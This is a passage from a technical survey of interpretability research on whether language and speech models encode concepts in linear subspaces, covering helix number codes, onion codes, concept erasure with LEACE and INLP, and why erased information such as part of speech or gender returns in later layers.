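Numbers are a more natural candidate for a line than days are, because they have an order and no cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, nevertheless found both a line and several circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They approximate the representation of a number $a$ from 0 to 99 as

$$h_a=C\,\Big(a,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\;\dots,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)^{\top},$$

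where $C$ is a fixed matrix and the periods $T_1,\dots,T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 returns to the same point every ten numbers, so its angle gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. Combined with the linear term, each circle becomes a helix.

To test whether addition relies on this structure, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's representation with an approximation of the correct number's representation. They measured how much each replacement raised the correct answer's output score at the layer where that replacement worked best.

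| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The whole original representation | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles (helix) | 7.21 |
| Four circles only | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial in $a$ | 3.09 |

The helix did better than the same number of principal components. Deleting its dimensions harmed performance on addition about as much as deleting the whole representation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the original helix's success doesn't come merely from having many adjustable terms.

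These results refute the idea that a number is encoded along one direction. But they support the idea that numbers are encoded in a linear subspace for addition, since everything in the formula lies in the span of the nine columns of $C$. This subspace doesn't seem to contain everything about numbers, because the principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that there may be additional structure.

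The best-fitting line through GPT-J's number representations had an $R^2$ of 0.997. But when the researchers added numbers by adding their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J gets over 80 per cent right. They suggest that circles protect against small errors, which accumulate when the position on a line has to distinguish a hundred values. That explanation is a conjecture, but the comparison shows that a nearly perfect linear fit can miss structure that matters.

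The helix also shows how linear erasure could mislead. If the label is the number's size, LEACE deletes a single direction. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 barely covary with size, so they would stay almost intact and a nonlinear probe could still read the last digit. If each number had its own label, LEACE would delete the entire helix.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025) found something similar in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model must track the number of characters since the last break. A linear probe predicted this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But the average representations for the counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of the variation among them took six principal components.

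Deleting these components in an early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. Changing the count within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise, because neighbouring counts would be too hard to distinguish on a straight line, and a separate dimension for every count would take up too much space. Deleting only the successful probe's direction would leave most of the curve behind.

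Like the circle of days, the curve can also be described another way, here with ten sparse features. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at a time. The curve passes close to the ten features' directions in turn. Later steps in the model also apply linear operations to the curve. For example, some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with the curve for the line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near.

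Such curves and circles are often called manifolds. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gave the idea a formal basis, which Gupta and colleagues describe as relating the geometry of the representations to the structure of the underlying feature. Lee and colleagues list this work, that of Engels and colleagues, and a spiral for the periodic table in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. A curve is a problem for the subspace hypothesis only if it spans too many dimensions to fit in a small subspace. The six dimensions in Claude 3.5 Haiku are few, although capturing 95 per cent of the variation among averages doesn't mean they capture all the information about the count.

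### Onion codes in recurrent networks

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that is harder to reconcile with the linear view. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and compress it into a single vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30. The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it occurred and used magnitude to encode its position.

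A one-dimensional example shows how this can work. Let token A be $+1$ and token B be $-1$, and multiply the first token by 1, the second by ½ and the third by ¼. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac14=0.75.$$

The sum is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting its contribution leaves $-0.25$, so the second token is B. Adding back $0.5$ leaves $0.25$, so the third is A. The researchers call this an onion representation because one has to peel off each layer to reach the next. A linear rule can identify the third token in only five of the eight possible sequences.

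To test for separate subspaces, the researchers tried to assign some dimensions of a rotated vector to each position, or to each pair of neighbouring tokens, and swap them between sequences. To test for an onion code, they subtracted a learned vector for the old token and added one for the new token, both scaled according to position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network then produced the intended sequence.

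| Size of the network's vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion code | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion edit also works in large networks that have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The case that the smallest networks use a nonlinear code also depends on the failure of both linear alternatives. These networks probably use a nonlinear code because they have only 48 or 64 dimensions for nearly 300 combinations of token and position.

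As Csordás and colleagues say, the result is a counterexample to the strong form, because no position has its own subspace. Its implications for the subspace hypothesis are less clear. In the one-dimensional example, the average value is $0.25$ when the third token is A and $-0.25$ when it is B, so LEACE deletes the line. This removes all the information about the third token, but also removes the first two. An idealised onion code with 30 tokens has the same problem. Erasing the token at one position requires deleting every direction in which the tokens differ, which also erases the tokens at the other positions. The subspace therefore satisfies completeness but fails Guerner and colleagues' stability criterion, that the remainder should keep all unrelated information.

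Neither a linear probe nor an ordinary neural network could read the whole sequence from the final vector of the 64-dimensional networks, but a probe designed to read and remove one token at a time was 98 per cent accurate. In an erasure experiment, the failure of a standard nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that the vector no longer contains the information.

There is no direct evidence of onion codes in transformers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could use such codes, since large language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, but they didn't test this. Their own larger networks used linear subspaces when they had enough room. Peeling also suits a task that retrieves tokens in a fixed order, but would be awkward for a model that needs any of its stored information at any time.

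### Shells that LEACE leaves intact

Circles and onion codes have different class means, at least with suitable labels, so LEACE has something to delete. In concentric shells, the class means are the same. If class 0 is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and class 1 around a circle of radius 3 with the same centre, both means are at the centre. LEACE therefore changes nothing, even though distance from the centre identifies the class without error.

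Deleting a line by hand doesn't help much. If a researcher removes $x$, any point with $|y|>1$ must belong to class 1, and guessing class 1 for those points and class 0 for the rest is right about 89 per cent of the time if the classes are equally common. Removing all the information requires deleting the whole plane. For spherical shells in $d$ dimensions, it requires deleting all $d$ dimensions, because every remaining direction is still more spread out for the outer shell. If $d$ is large, the subspace hypothesis is false in any useful sense. Finer class labels solve the problem only if they also distinguish where on the shell a point lies.

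Language models may contain at least a small version of this pattern. Gupta and colleagues found that doubtful prompts had representations closer to the centre of the circle of days. If we labelled prompts "certain" and "doubtful", and every day were equally common in both groups, the class means within the plane would roughly coincide, and LEACE would leave the difference in radius. Engels and colleagues found that the days in GPT-2 form something like a cone, with the radius of the circle varying along a third axis. A linear probe could read the radius from that axis, but deleting the axis would leave the same information in the plane. The radius therefore has a linear and a nonlinear copy, although a three-dimensional subspace still holds both.

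For more complicated concepts, the evidence is indirect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines why adding a vector to Llama 2-7B-Chat's representations reliably produces some behaviours and not others. Across 36 datasets, steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Such behaviours might be encoded in shells, but they might also occupy several ordinary directions, or the examples might not isolate them well.

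### Centroids and neurons

A different proposal keeps the directions but looks for them among other vectors. Close to any given input, a network behaves approximately like a linear map plus a constant. The slopes of that map form a matrix $J$, the Jacobian, with one row for each output. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, add up its rows to get a vector they call a centroid,

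$$\mu=J^{\top}\mathbf{1},$$

and propose that features are directions among these vectors. Despite the name, a centroid isn't a class mean. For the two units $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$, it is $1$ at every positive $y$ and $-1$ at every negative one. It identifies the linear rule that the network applies to the input, and ignores the input's exact position.

Walker and colleagues tested the proposal on pictures of clothing, which they coloured either at random or in a way that revealed the type of garment. Linear probes on ordinary representations recovered the colour even when it was irrelevant to the classifier's task, whereas probes on centroids recovered it only to the extent that it was relevant. In GPT2-Large, a score based on centroids ranked a neuron known to promote the word "an" at around the 99.8th percentile of its layer.

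Lee and colleagues count an earlier version of Walker and colleagues' work among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. It's hard to see what it refutes, because Walker and colleagues argue that in a ReLU network two groups of inputs can be distinct features only if some layer separates their ordinary representations linearly. They object that such separation isn't sufficient, since the network may ignore it. Whether the network uses information that can be read linearly doesn't affect whether a subspace holds all the information about a concept.

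Two publications from late 2026 give evidence against another part of the usual linear picture, its choice of axes. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Both findings conflict with superposition, which implies that individual neurons should mix unrelated concepts.

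Both findings are consistent with linearity. A neuron in a feed-forward block adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the representation, so a concept with its own neuron also has its own direction. But treating positive and negative activations separately matters for erasure. If the two signs of a neuron's activation represent different concepts, both concepts lie on the same line, and deleting that line to erase one also erases the other.

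## Why erased information comes back

A later layer gets all its information about the input from the representations that earlier layers pass on. The weights store what the network learned in training, but nothing about the current sentence. So if a probe on a later layer can identify a word as a noun, information about its part of speech must have survived the erasure somewhere in the edited layer. The probe's success alone doesn't show where the information survived or in what form.

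### What recovery proves

Write $S$ for the vectors of all the tokens at the edited layer, $r(S)$ for the same vectors after the erasure, and $h'$ for one token's vector at a later layer. The network computes $h'$ from $r(S)$ alone. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such processing can lose information about a concept $C$ but never add any:

$$I(C;h')\;\le\;I(C;r(S)).$$

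A probe that beats guessing on new examples shows that the left side is above zero, so the right side must be too. Recovering the concept this way refutes any claim that the erasure removed it completely. It doesn't refute the linear subspace hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns one vector at a time and $r(S)$ includes every token's vector. The researcher may also have deleted the wrong subspace.

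Linear probes seem to break this rule when they fail at the edited layer and succeed a few layers later. But the inequality covers all the information, not just the part that a restricted family of predictors can use. In their work on guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues measure the usable part with a quantity called $\mathcal{V}$-information,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to C)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(C\mid X),$$

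where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the lowest expected log loss that predictors in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C\mid X)$ is the lowest they can reach with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors, a nonlinear step can raise the quantity from zero. When a linear probe starts to work again, the layers in between have changed the form of the information or moved it from another token.

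### Nonlinear traces in the same vector

Linear guardedness requires only equal class means, so a concept can survive in the same vector in a form that linear probes can't detect. A feed-forward block can make it linear again, as in the earlier example with four points. Transformers also rescale each vector to a standard length at every layer, and this alone may be enough. The edited points in that example were $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ in class 0, and $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ in class 1. Dividing each point by its length makes the first coordinate 0.71 in class 0 and 0.32 in class 1, so a linear probe can separate the classes without error.

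In a small experiment in *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop reporting one feature. When this second round of training could also change the compression step, a linear probe's chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one fell from 0.867 to 0.511, where 0.5 is guessing. More flexible predictors still detected a remnant of the feature. Training, rather than a linear edit, made the feature harder to detect, so the experiment shows only that information can survive when a linear probe fails.

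*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* concludes that nonlinear remnants of syntax should be negligible. Part of its evidence comes from linear probes on the encoder's last layer after LEACE had scrubbed syntax from the network. But LEACE is designed to make such probes fail, so their failure can't show that nothing nonlinear remains. The models' performance after scrubbing is better evidence, because any nonlinear remnant they could use would have limited the drop in performance.

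To test whether the erased information survives in the edited token's own vector, one could stop that token from attending to any other token and run the remaining layers. Any erased information that these layers recover must come from the vector itself. Training a nonlinear probe at the edited layer is a more direct test, but a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is gone unless that type of probe can read the way it is encoded.

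### Information in other tokens

Attention can bring a concept back from tokens that the erasure left alone. Elazar and colleagues fitted INLP only to words, so they did not edit the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, and later layers could have copied information from these. But these tokens seem unlikely to have supplied most of what the probes recovered, because a couple of vectors would have had to store a separate tag for every word in the sentence.

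The neighbouring words are a more plausible source, even though the researchers edited their vectors too. The eraser makes it hard to predict each word's *own* tag from its vector, but doesn't target information about the next word. For example, the vector for "the" may encode that a noun is probably coming, in directions that have little to do with the tag of "the". Attention can carry that information to the noun's vector.

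The same gap is more obvious in the astronomy model, where LEACE guarded only the average of each galaxy's 585 tokens. If a concept raised a coordinate in half of the tokens and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the average would be guarded, but every token would still contain information about the concept. The concept's return after a single attention step is therefore unsurprising. Applying an eraser to each token would test this explanation.

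After LEACE erased the representation of the galaxy's spread in that model, the lasting drop in the $R^2$ for redshift was about five times as large as under a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* infers that the recovered representation is an incomplete substitute for the erased one. So a probe can recover a concept almost perfectly even though the network has lost something it used.

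### Recomputation from the identity of the word

A network can also recompute an erased concept from a correlated feature, such as part of speech from the word's identity. BERT starts from a fixed embedding for each visible word. With 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, LEACE removes at most 11 of the 768 dimensions, so the remaining dimensions can still encode the word's identity.

There is some evidence that word identity survives much heavier erasure. In the study of compositional generalization, a linear classifier trained on the encoder's last layer after syntax was scrubbed from the translation models translated single content words from English into Japanese only slightly worse than before the scrubbing.

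The contrast between visible and masked words partly fits this explanation. Recovery from an early erasure was poor when the word was masked. At that depth, the vector for a masked word probably can't identify the word, so later layers can't use it to look up the word's tag.

But the neighbouring words are visible in both versions, and the unedited model infers a masked word's part of speech from them. If later layers can recompute a visible word's tag from its identity, they should also be able to recompute the neighbours' tags and infer the masked word's tag from those, but they mostly failed to. Perhaps early layers make this inference and later ones can't repeat it, which would fit the finding that erasing part of speech from masked words did much of its harm around layer 3. Or INLP may have damaged more than part of speech. The contrast suggests that BERT recomputes tags for visible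 words, but it doesn't explain the masked result.

Erasing word identity along with part of speech would be a natural test, but it isn't practical because BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. The differences between the tokens' mean vectors could span the whole space, and LEACE would then delete everything.

Ambiguous words offer a better test. "Run" and "watch" can each be a noun or a verb, so the word alone is only enough to guess its more common tag. If the later layers only look up each word's tag and can't attend to the context, probes should predict the same tag for "run" in every sentence. If the probes do better than that, the edited vector must still contain information about how the sentence uses the word.

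### Does a lookup count as nonlinear encoding?

Suppose a language has two nouns and two verbs, all equally common, and a model gives each word its own direction:

$$n_1=(1,0,0,0),\quad n_2=(0,1,0,0),\quad v_1=(0,0,1,0),\quad v_2=(0,0,0,1).$$

Both word identity and part of speech are linear here. The first two coordinates add up to 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. To erase part of speech, LEACE deletes the direction $(1,1,-1,-1)$, but the four words remain distinct. Apart from a coordinate that is the same for all of them, they now lie in a plane:

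| Word | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | 0.71 | 0 |
| $n_2$ | −0.71 | 0 |
| $v_1$ | 0 | 0.71 |
| $v_2$ | 0 | −0.71 |

Both class means are $(0,0)$, so part of speech is linearly guarded. But the rule "noun if $|x|>|y|$" still classifies every point correctly, because the points form an XOR pattern rotated by 45 degrees. Linear erasure has turned a linear code into one that only a nonlinear probe can read. A nonlinear trace after erasure is therefore not evidence that the model used a nonlinear code before it.

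Whether this counts against the linear subspace hypothesis depends on which of the two readings described earlier we use. It does if the subspace has to hold everything that helps to predict part of speech. Guerner and colleagues' reading instead requires part of speech to vary independently of the rest of the vector. This makes sense for "run", which can be a noun or a verb, but hardly for "of", which can't be a noun. Much of the vocabulary is like "of" in having a fixed part of speech.

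A more useful question is whether the edited vector says anything about the tag beyond what the word does. With $W$ for the word and $PH$ for what remains of the representation, the test is whether

$$I(C;PH\mid W)>0.$$

If this quantity is zero, the model encodes words, and the tag can be looked up from the word, so calling this a nonlinear encoding of part of speech would be misleading. If the quantity is positive, the vector holds information about this particular use of the word. That information might still be linear, because the tags' means can be equal across the whole dataset but differ among the occurrences of "run". To remove it, the eraser would have to equalise the means within each word as well.

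A critic can object that this defense of linearity is too easy, since one can redescribe any finite set of points by giving each its own feature. The objection matters where nobody has shown that the model uses the finer features. It is weaker for visible words, since BERT receives each word's identity as input and has to reproduce it at the output.

### A second subspace, or the wrong direction

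Information can also survive because the erased subspace wasn't the only one from which a linear probe could read the concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, give the most systematic evidence on this. They evaluate a candidate subspace with four measures, each based on a linear probe:

- *Retention* is the accuracy of predicting the concept from inside the subspace.
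- *Leakage* is the accuracy of predicting the concept from what lies outside it.
- *Purity* is the error rate in predicting a different concept from inside the subspace.
- *Interference* is the error rate in predicting that other concept from outside the subspace.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. The researchers estimate the subspace on one set of data, train the probes on a second and test them on a third, so the results show whether both the subspace and the probe work on new examples. Earlier studies often merged these sets.

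They applied this to BERT's representations of short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They took one subspace from the weights of a multinomial logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, and another from LEACE. For gender, the other concept is profession, and vice versa. All figures are percentages, and the ideal values come from probes on the full representation or from always guessing the most common label.

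| Concept and method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

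The classifier and LEACE each find a one-dimensional subspace that predicts gender almost perfectly. Deleting the classifier's subspace leaves gender just as easy to predict, but deleting LEACE's removes most of the information about it. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept can have several subspaces with high retention, so its representation can be redundant. A study of a concept's geometry may get different results depending on which of these subspaces it uses.

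The measures can also diverge between concepts. Gender can be predicted from the classifier's profession subspace with 86.5 per cent accuracy, but deleting that subspace makes gender no harder to predict, which again suggests redundancy. Deleting LEACE's profession subspace raises the error on gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent, while deleting its gender subspace hardly affects profession. An overlap between two concepts can thus appear when the larger one is erased but not when the smaller one is.

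The gender result doesn't prove that BERT stores gender twice, however. Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that reads gender along the same direction as LEACE, had the same retention, 99.3 per cent, but deleting that direction left a leakage of 99.0. Deleting the difference between the class means gave a leakage of 58.6, the same as LEACE. So LEACE's advantage comes from the direction it deletes, not the one it reads. A single copy of gender could produce this pattern if the best direction for reading it differed from the one along which the class means differ. Two noisy copies could also produce it, because one deletion can equalise the class means in both.

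A second linear copy can explain why information returns after INLP or after deleting a classifier's direction, but not after exact LEACE if the copy is in the same vector, because the equal-means theorem covers every direction at once. Rerunning the experiment with LEACE is therefore enough to rule out this source, provided the class means are equal on the data used for the test.

### Erasers that fail on new data

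LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. On unseen biographies, a classifier could still predict gender after erasure with 58.6 per cent accuracy, five points above always guessing the more common gender. With BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, the accuracy was 68.5 per cent. LEACE doesn't directly control accuracy, but later layers could amplify a remnant of this size.

Leakage was worse in HuBERT, a transformer that represents speech. Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to erase information in its eleventh layer about which of 39 speech sounds each short frame contained. They estimated the subspace from five hours of speech by 40 people, then trained and tested a probe on speech by 40 other people. The probe still predicted 29.6 per cent of the sounds correctly, compared with 7.8 per cent for guessing. With so much data, sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole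 gap, and the new voices probably shifted the class means.

For speaker identity, LEACE barely worked. Leakage was 54.4 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for guessing, and retention was 48.9 per cent, against 79.9 per cent for a probe on the full vector. Estimating the subspace from the same speakers and data used to train the probes reduced leakage to the ideal value. The failure therefore comes from generalising to new people, whose voices differ in ways that a subspace fitted to 40 voices does not capture.

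The researchers then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and varied its size. HuBERT's vectors have 768 dimensions.

| Dimensions deleted | Speaker accuracy afterwards (%) | Error on speech sounds afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 3.7 | 36.6 |

Without any deletion, the error on speech sounds was 12.2 per cent. Removing nearly all the linear information about speakers thus requires deleting most of the space, which eventually removes much of the information about speech sounds too. This is evidence against speaker identity occupying a small subspace, but it isn't evidence of a nonlinear code, since every probe here was linear. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any concept that has an open-ended set of values, such as faces or languages. The problem should be milder for part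 of speech and grammatical number, which have few values, the same ones in the training and test data.

A simple check is to train a new linear probe at the edited layer and test it on held-out data before looking at later layers, as the astronomy study did.

### Backup components

The self-repair described earlier might seem to explain recovery too. McGrath and colleagues, who call it the Hydra effect, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the word the model had originally ranked highest.

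In the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less once the original contribution was gone. This compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where almost all of it came from these feed-forward layers.

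Reduced suppression restores a word's score without restoring any information. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, one component adds $x$ to a word's score and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Disabling the first component also removes the second's response, so the score falls by only $0.3x$, as if something had replaced the missing $0.7x$. The paper also attributes part of self-repair to normalisation. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling step enlarges everything left, including other evidence for the same word. This could account for around 30 per cent of a disabled attention head's direct effect on the score.

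McGrath and colleagues themselves ask whether there is a Hydra effect for features as well as for output scores, and leave the question open.

Experiments on self-repair also differ from concept erasure in what they remove. Erasing a concept edits the sum of everything written so far, whereas disabling a layer deletes only what that layer would have added. The layer's input stays intact, and later layers can read it too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one has just added. Doubling the previous layer's contribution strengthened the reversal. Removing it led the next layer to instead add something that pointed partly in the missing direction.

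The next layer still received the vector from which the removed layer would have computed its contribution, so it may have done some of the same computation. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that other self-repair mechanisms could be responsible.

They also examined how a layer in Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes in its input. Many of the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly had a response close to $-1$, which means that the layer cancels nearly all of a small change along that direction, so the value that comes out hardly depends on the value that went in. If a concept's direction is one of these, erasing the concept there may achieve little, because the next layer overwrites the direction with a value derived from the rest of the state. Patrawala and colleagues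 didn't test directions for concepts, so this is only a possibility.

Backup components can explain how a concept returns, but they still need a source for the information, such as a nonlinear trace, another token or the identity of the word. One can test whether a component compensates for the erasure by comparing what it writes about the concept with and without it. If it writes the same in both cases, the component was already redundant and is not compensating.

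### Leaving one source open at a time

If several sources can each restore an erased concept, removing them one at a time will make every one look unnecessary. In the astronomy model, one attention head predicted a galaxy's spread better than any other, with an $R^2$ of 0.767, but silencing it changed the accuracy of redshift predictions by less than 0.002. A probe on the other eleven heads could still predict the spread with an $R^2$ of 0.771. It is better to remove all the sources but one and see whether the concept still comes back.

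For part of speech in a language model, the experiment could begin as follows:

1. Divide the data into three parts, as Naowarat and colleagues do, and fit LEACE to the first.
2. Apply it to every token at one layer, including the special tokens.
3. Train a linear probe on the edited vectors from the second part and test it on the third. If its loss is lower than that of a constant guess, fit the eraser to more data before going on. This deals with second linear copies and with erasers that fail to generalise.
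4. Run the remaining layers under each condition in the table, and train new probes on their output.

| What the later layers receive | Source left open |
|---|---|
| The word's average edited vector over many sentences, with no attention to other tokens | Word identity |
| The word's own edited vector, with no attention to other tokens | Word identity and any other trace in the same vector |
| One average vector in place of every target word, with attention to the other words | Neighbouring words |
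| One average vector in place of every target word, with attention only to the special tokens | Special tokens |

The comparison between the top two conditions matters most for the linear subspace hypothesis, and it is clearest for ambiguous words. For these words, the eraser should also equalise the tags' mean vectors within each word, so that no linear trace of the tag remains among the occurrences of, for example, "run". If the tag can then be recovered better with an occurrence's own vector than with the word's average vector, the difference comes from a nonlinear trace of that particular use. If recovery is the same with both, the later layers are looking up the tag from the word's identity.

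Each condition also puts the network in an unusual state, which could lower recovery for reasons unrelated to the concept. Running the same four conditions without the erasure would show the most the probes could recover. To look for backup heads or blocks, one could repeat the run with several of the later attention heads and feed-forward blocks at a time replaced by their average outputs, and with only half of the concept's component erased. A head or block that compensates should add more information about the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

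If word identity explains the recovery of erased information in BERT's early layers, the average vector for each visible word should be enough to produce most of it. When the words are masked, the average vector should produce no recovery, because every target is the same token.

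## What nonlinear classifiers find after linear erasure

A nonlinear classifier trained at the edited layer can detect information that a linear erasure left behind, before later layers bring in information from elsewhere. Researchers first ran this test on gender in word embeddings, which have no later layers. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) found that a nonlinear method removed gender bias no better than a linear one, so they judged a linear subspace adequate. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with that study, found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender almost perfectly after a linear erasure. These conclusions look opposite, but most of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

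### Bias that survives debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg had already shown in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that removing the gender direction leaves much of the bias in place. After Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to other stereotypically female words. Gonen and Goldberg therefore counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest neighbours were male-biased before the edit. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words. It predicted the original bias of the other 4,000 with about 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent before debiasing.

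One direction therefore doesn't hold all the information about gender. But the rest isn't necessarily encoded nonlinearly, because a word's meaning also helps to predict its bias.

### Two studies with kernels

Both later studies used kernels, which turn linear methods into nonlinear ones. A kernel $\kappa$ measures how similar two vectors are, and equals the dot product of two longer vectors of features:

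$$\kappa(x,y)=\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(y).$$

For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel $(1+x\cdot y)^2$ corresponds to six features:

$$\Phi(x)=\big(1,\;\sqrt2\,x_1,\;\sqrt2\,x_2,\;x_1^2,\;\sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\;x_2^2\big).$$

A flat boundary in the space of these features can be a circle or a hyperbola in the original coordinates. Many linear algorithms use the data only through dot products, so replacing each dot product with a kernel makes them nonlinear without the need to compute the features. The Gaussian or RBF kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2)$, requires this approach because it corresponds to infinitely many features, which can't all be computed explicitly.

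Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction using principal component analysis. Vargas and Cotterell applied the same method to the features of several kernels and removed the resulting components from every word. The table gives their results for GloVe embeddings. The association score measures how much more strongly male names are associated with career words, relative to family words, than female names are.

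| Measure | Unedited | Linear | RBF | Sigmoid | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association score | 1.749 | 1.160 | 1.166 | 1.165 | 1.443 |
| Correlation of a profession's original bias with its male neighbours | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| Accuracy of an RBF classifier for gender (%) | 97.8 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 91.4 |
| Correlation with human ratings of word similarity | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.305 |

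The RBF and sigmoid kernels did about as well as linear removal, and the Laplace kernel did worse. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias, but cautioned that some other nonlinear technique might work better. After linear removal, their classifier still predicted gender correctly three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing, so the deleted subspace did not hold all the gender information.

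Ravfogel and colleagues instead kernelized RLACE, which trains a probe and a projection against each other. They mapped each GloVe vector to 1,024 features that approximate a kernel's, and removed the one direction whose removal most hurt the best linear classifier on those features. They then trained a small network to produce ordinary 300-dimensional vectors whose features roughly match the edited ones. They used the male-biased and female-biased words from the INLP study.

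After erasure with a linear kernel, a linear classifier predicted gender with 54 per cent accuracy, but a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97 per cent and a polynomial classifier 98. (The paper's introduction puts the figure after linear erasure at over 99 per cent, but in its results that is the accuracy before any erasure.)

The two studies agree on the measure they share. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the association of male and female names with science and arts fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel they used, including the linear one. This score compares average similarities between groups of words, so it mostly reflects differences between group averages. Linear erasure already removes those differences, so the score is poorly suited to finding nonlinear traces.

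Both studies also found that nonlinear classifiers could still detect gender after linear removal. An RBF classifier scored 96 per cent in the later study and 75.7 per cent in Vargas and Cotterell's earlier one. They trained theirs on 1,000 words instead of 7,350, which could explain much of the gap, but they also chose the deleted subspace differently. So nonlinear removal may be no better than linear removal, as the earlier study found, even though a nonlinear classifier can still detect gender after either.

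### Why protection against one kernel fails against another

Ravfogel and colleagues hoped to find a single kernel whose features contained all the information about gender, so that erasing gender from those features would prevent any classifier from predicting it. They didn't find one. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender, in per cent. In every column except "identical kernel", a classifier that uses the same type of nonlinear kernel as the eraser uses it with different settings, such as another value of $\gamma$.

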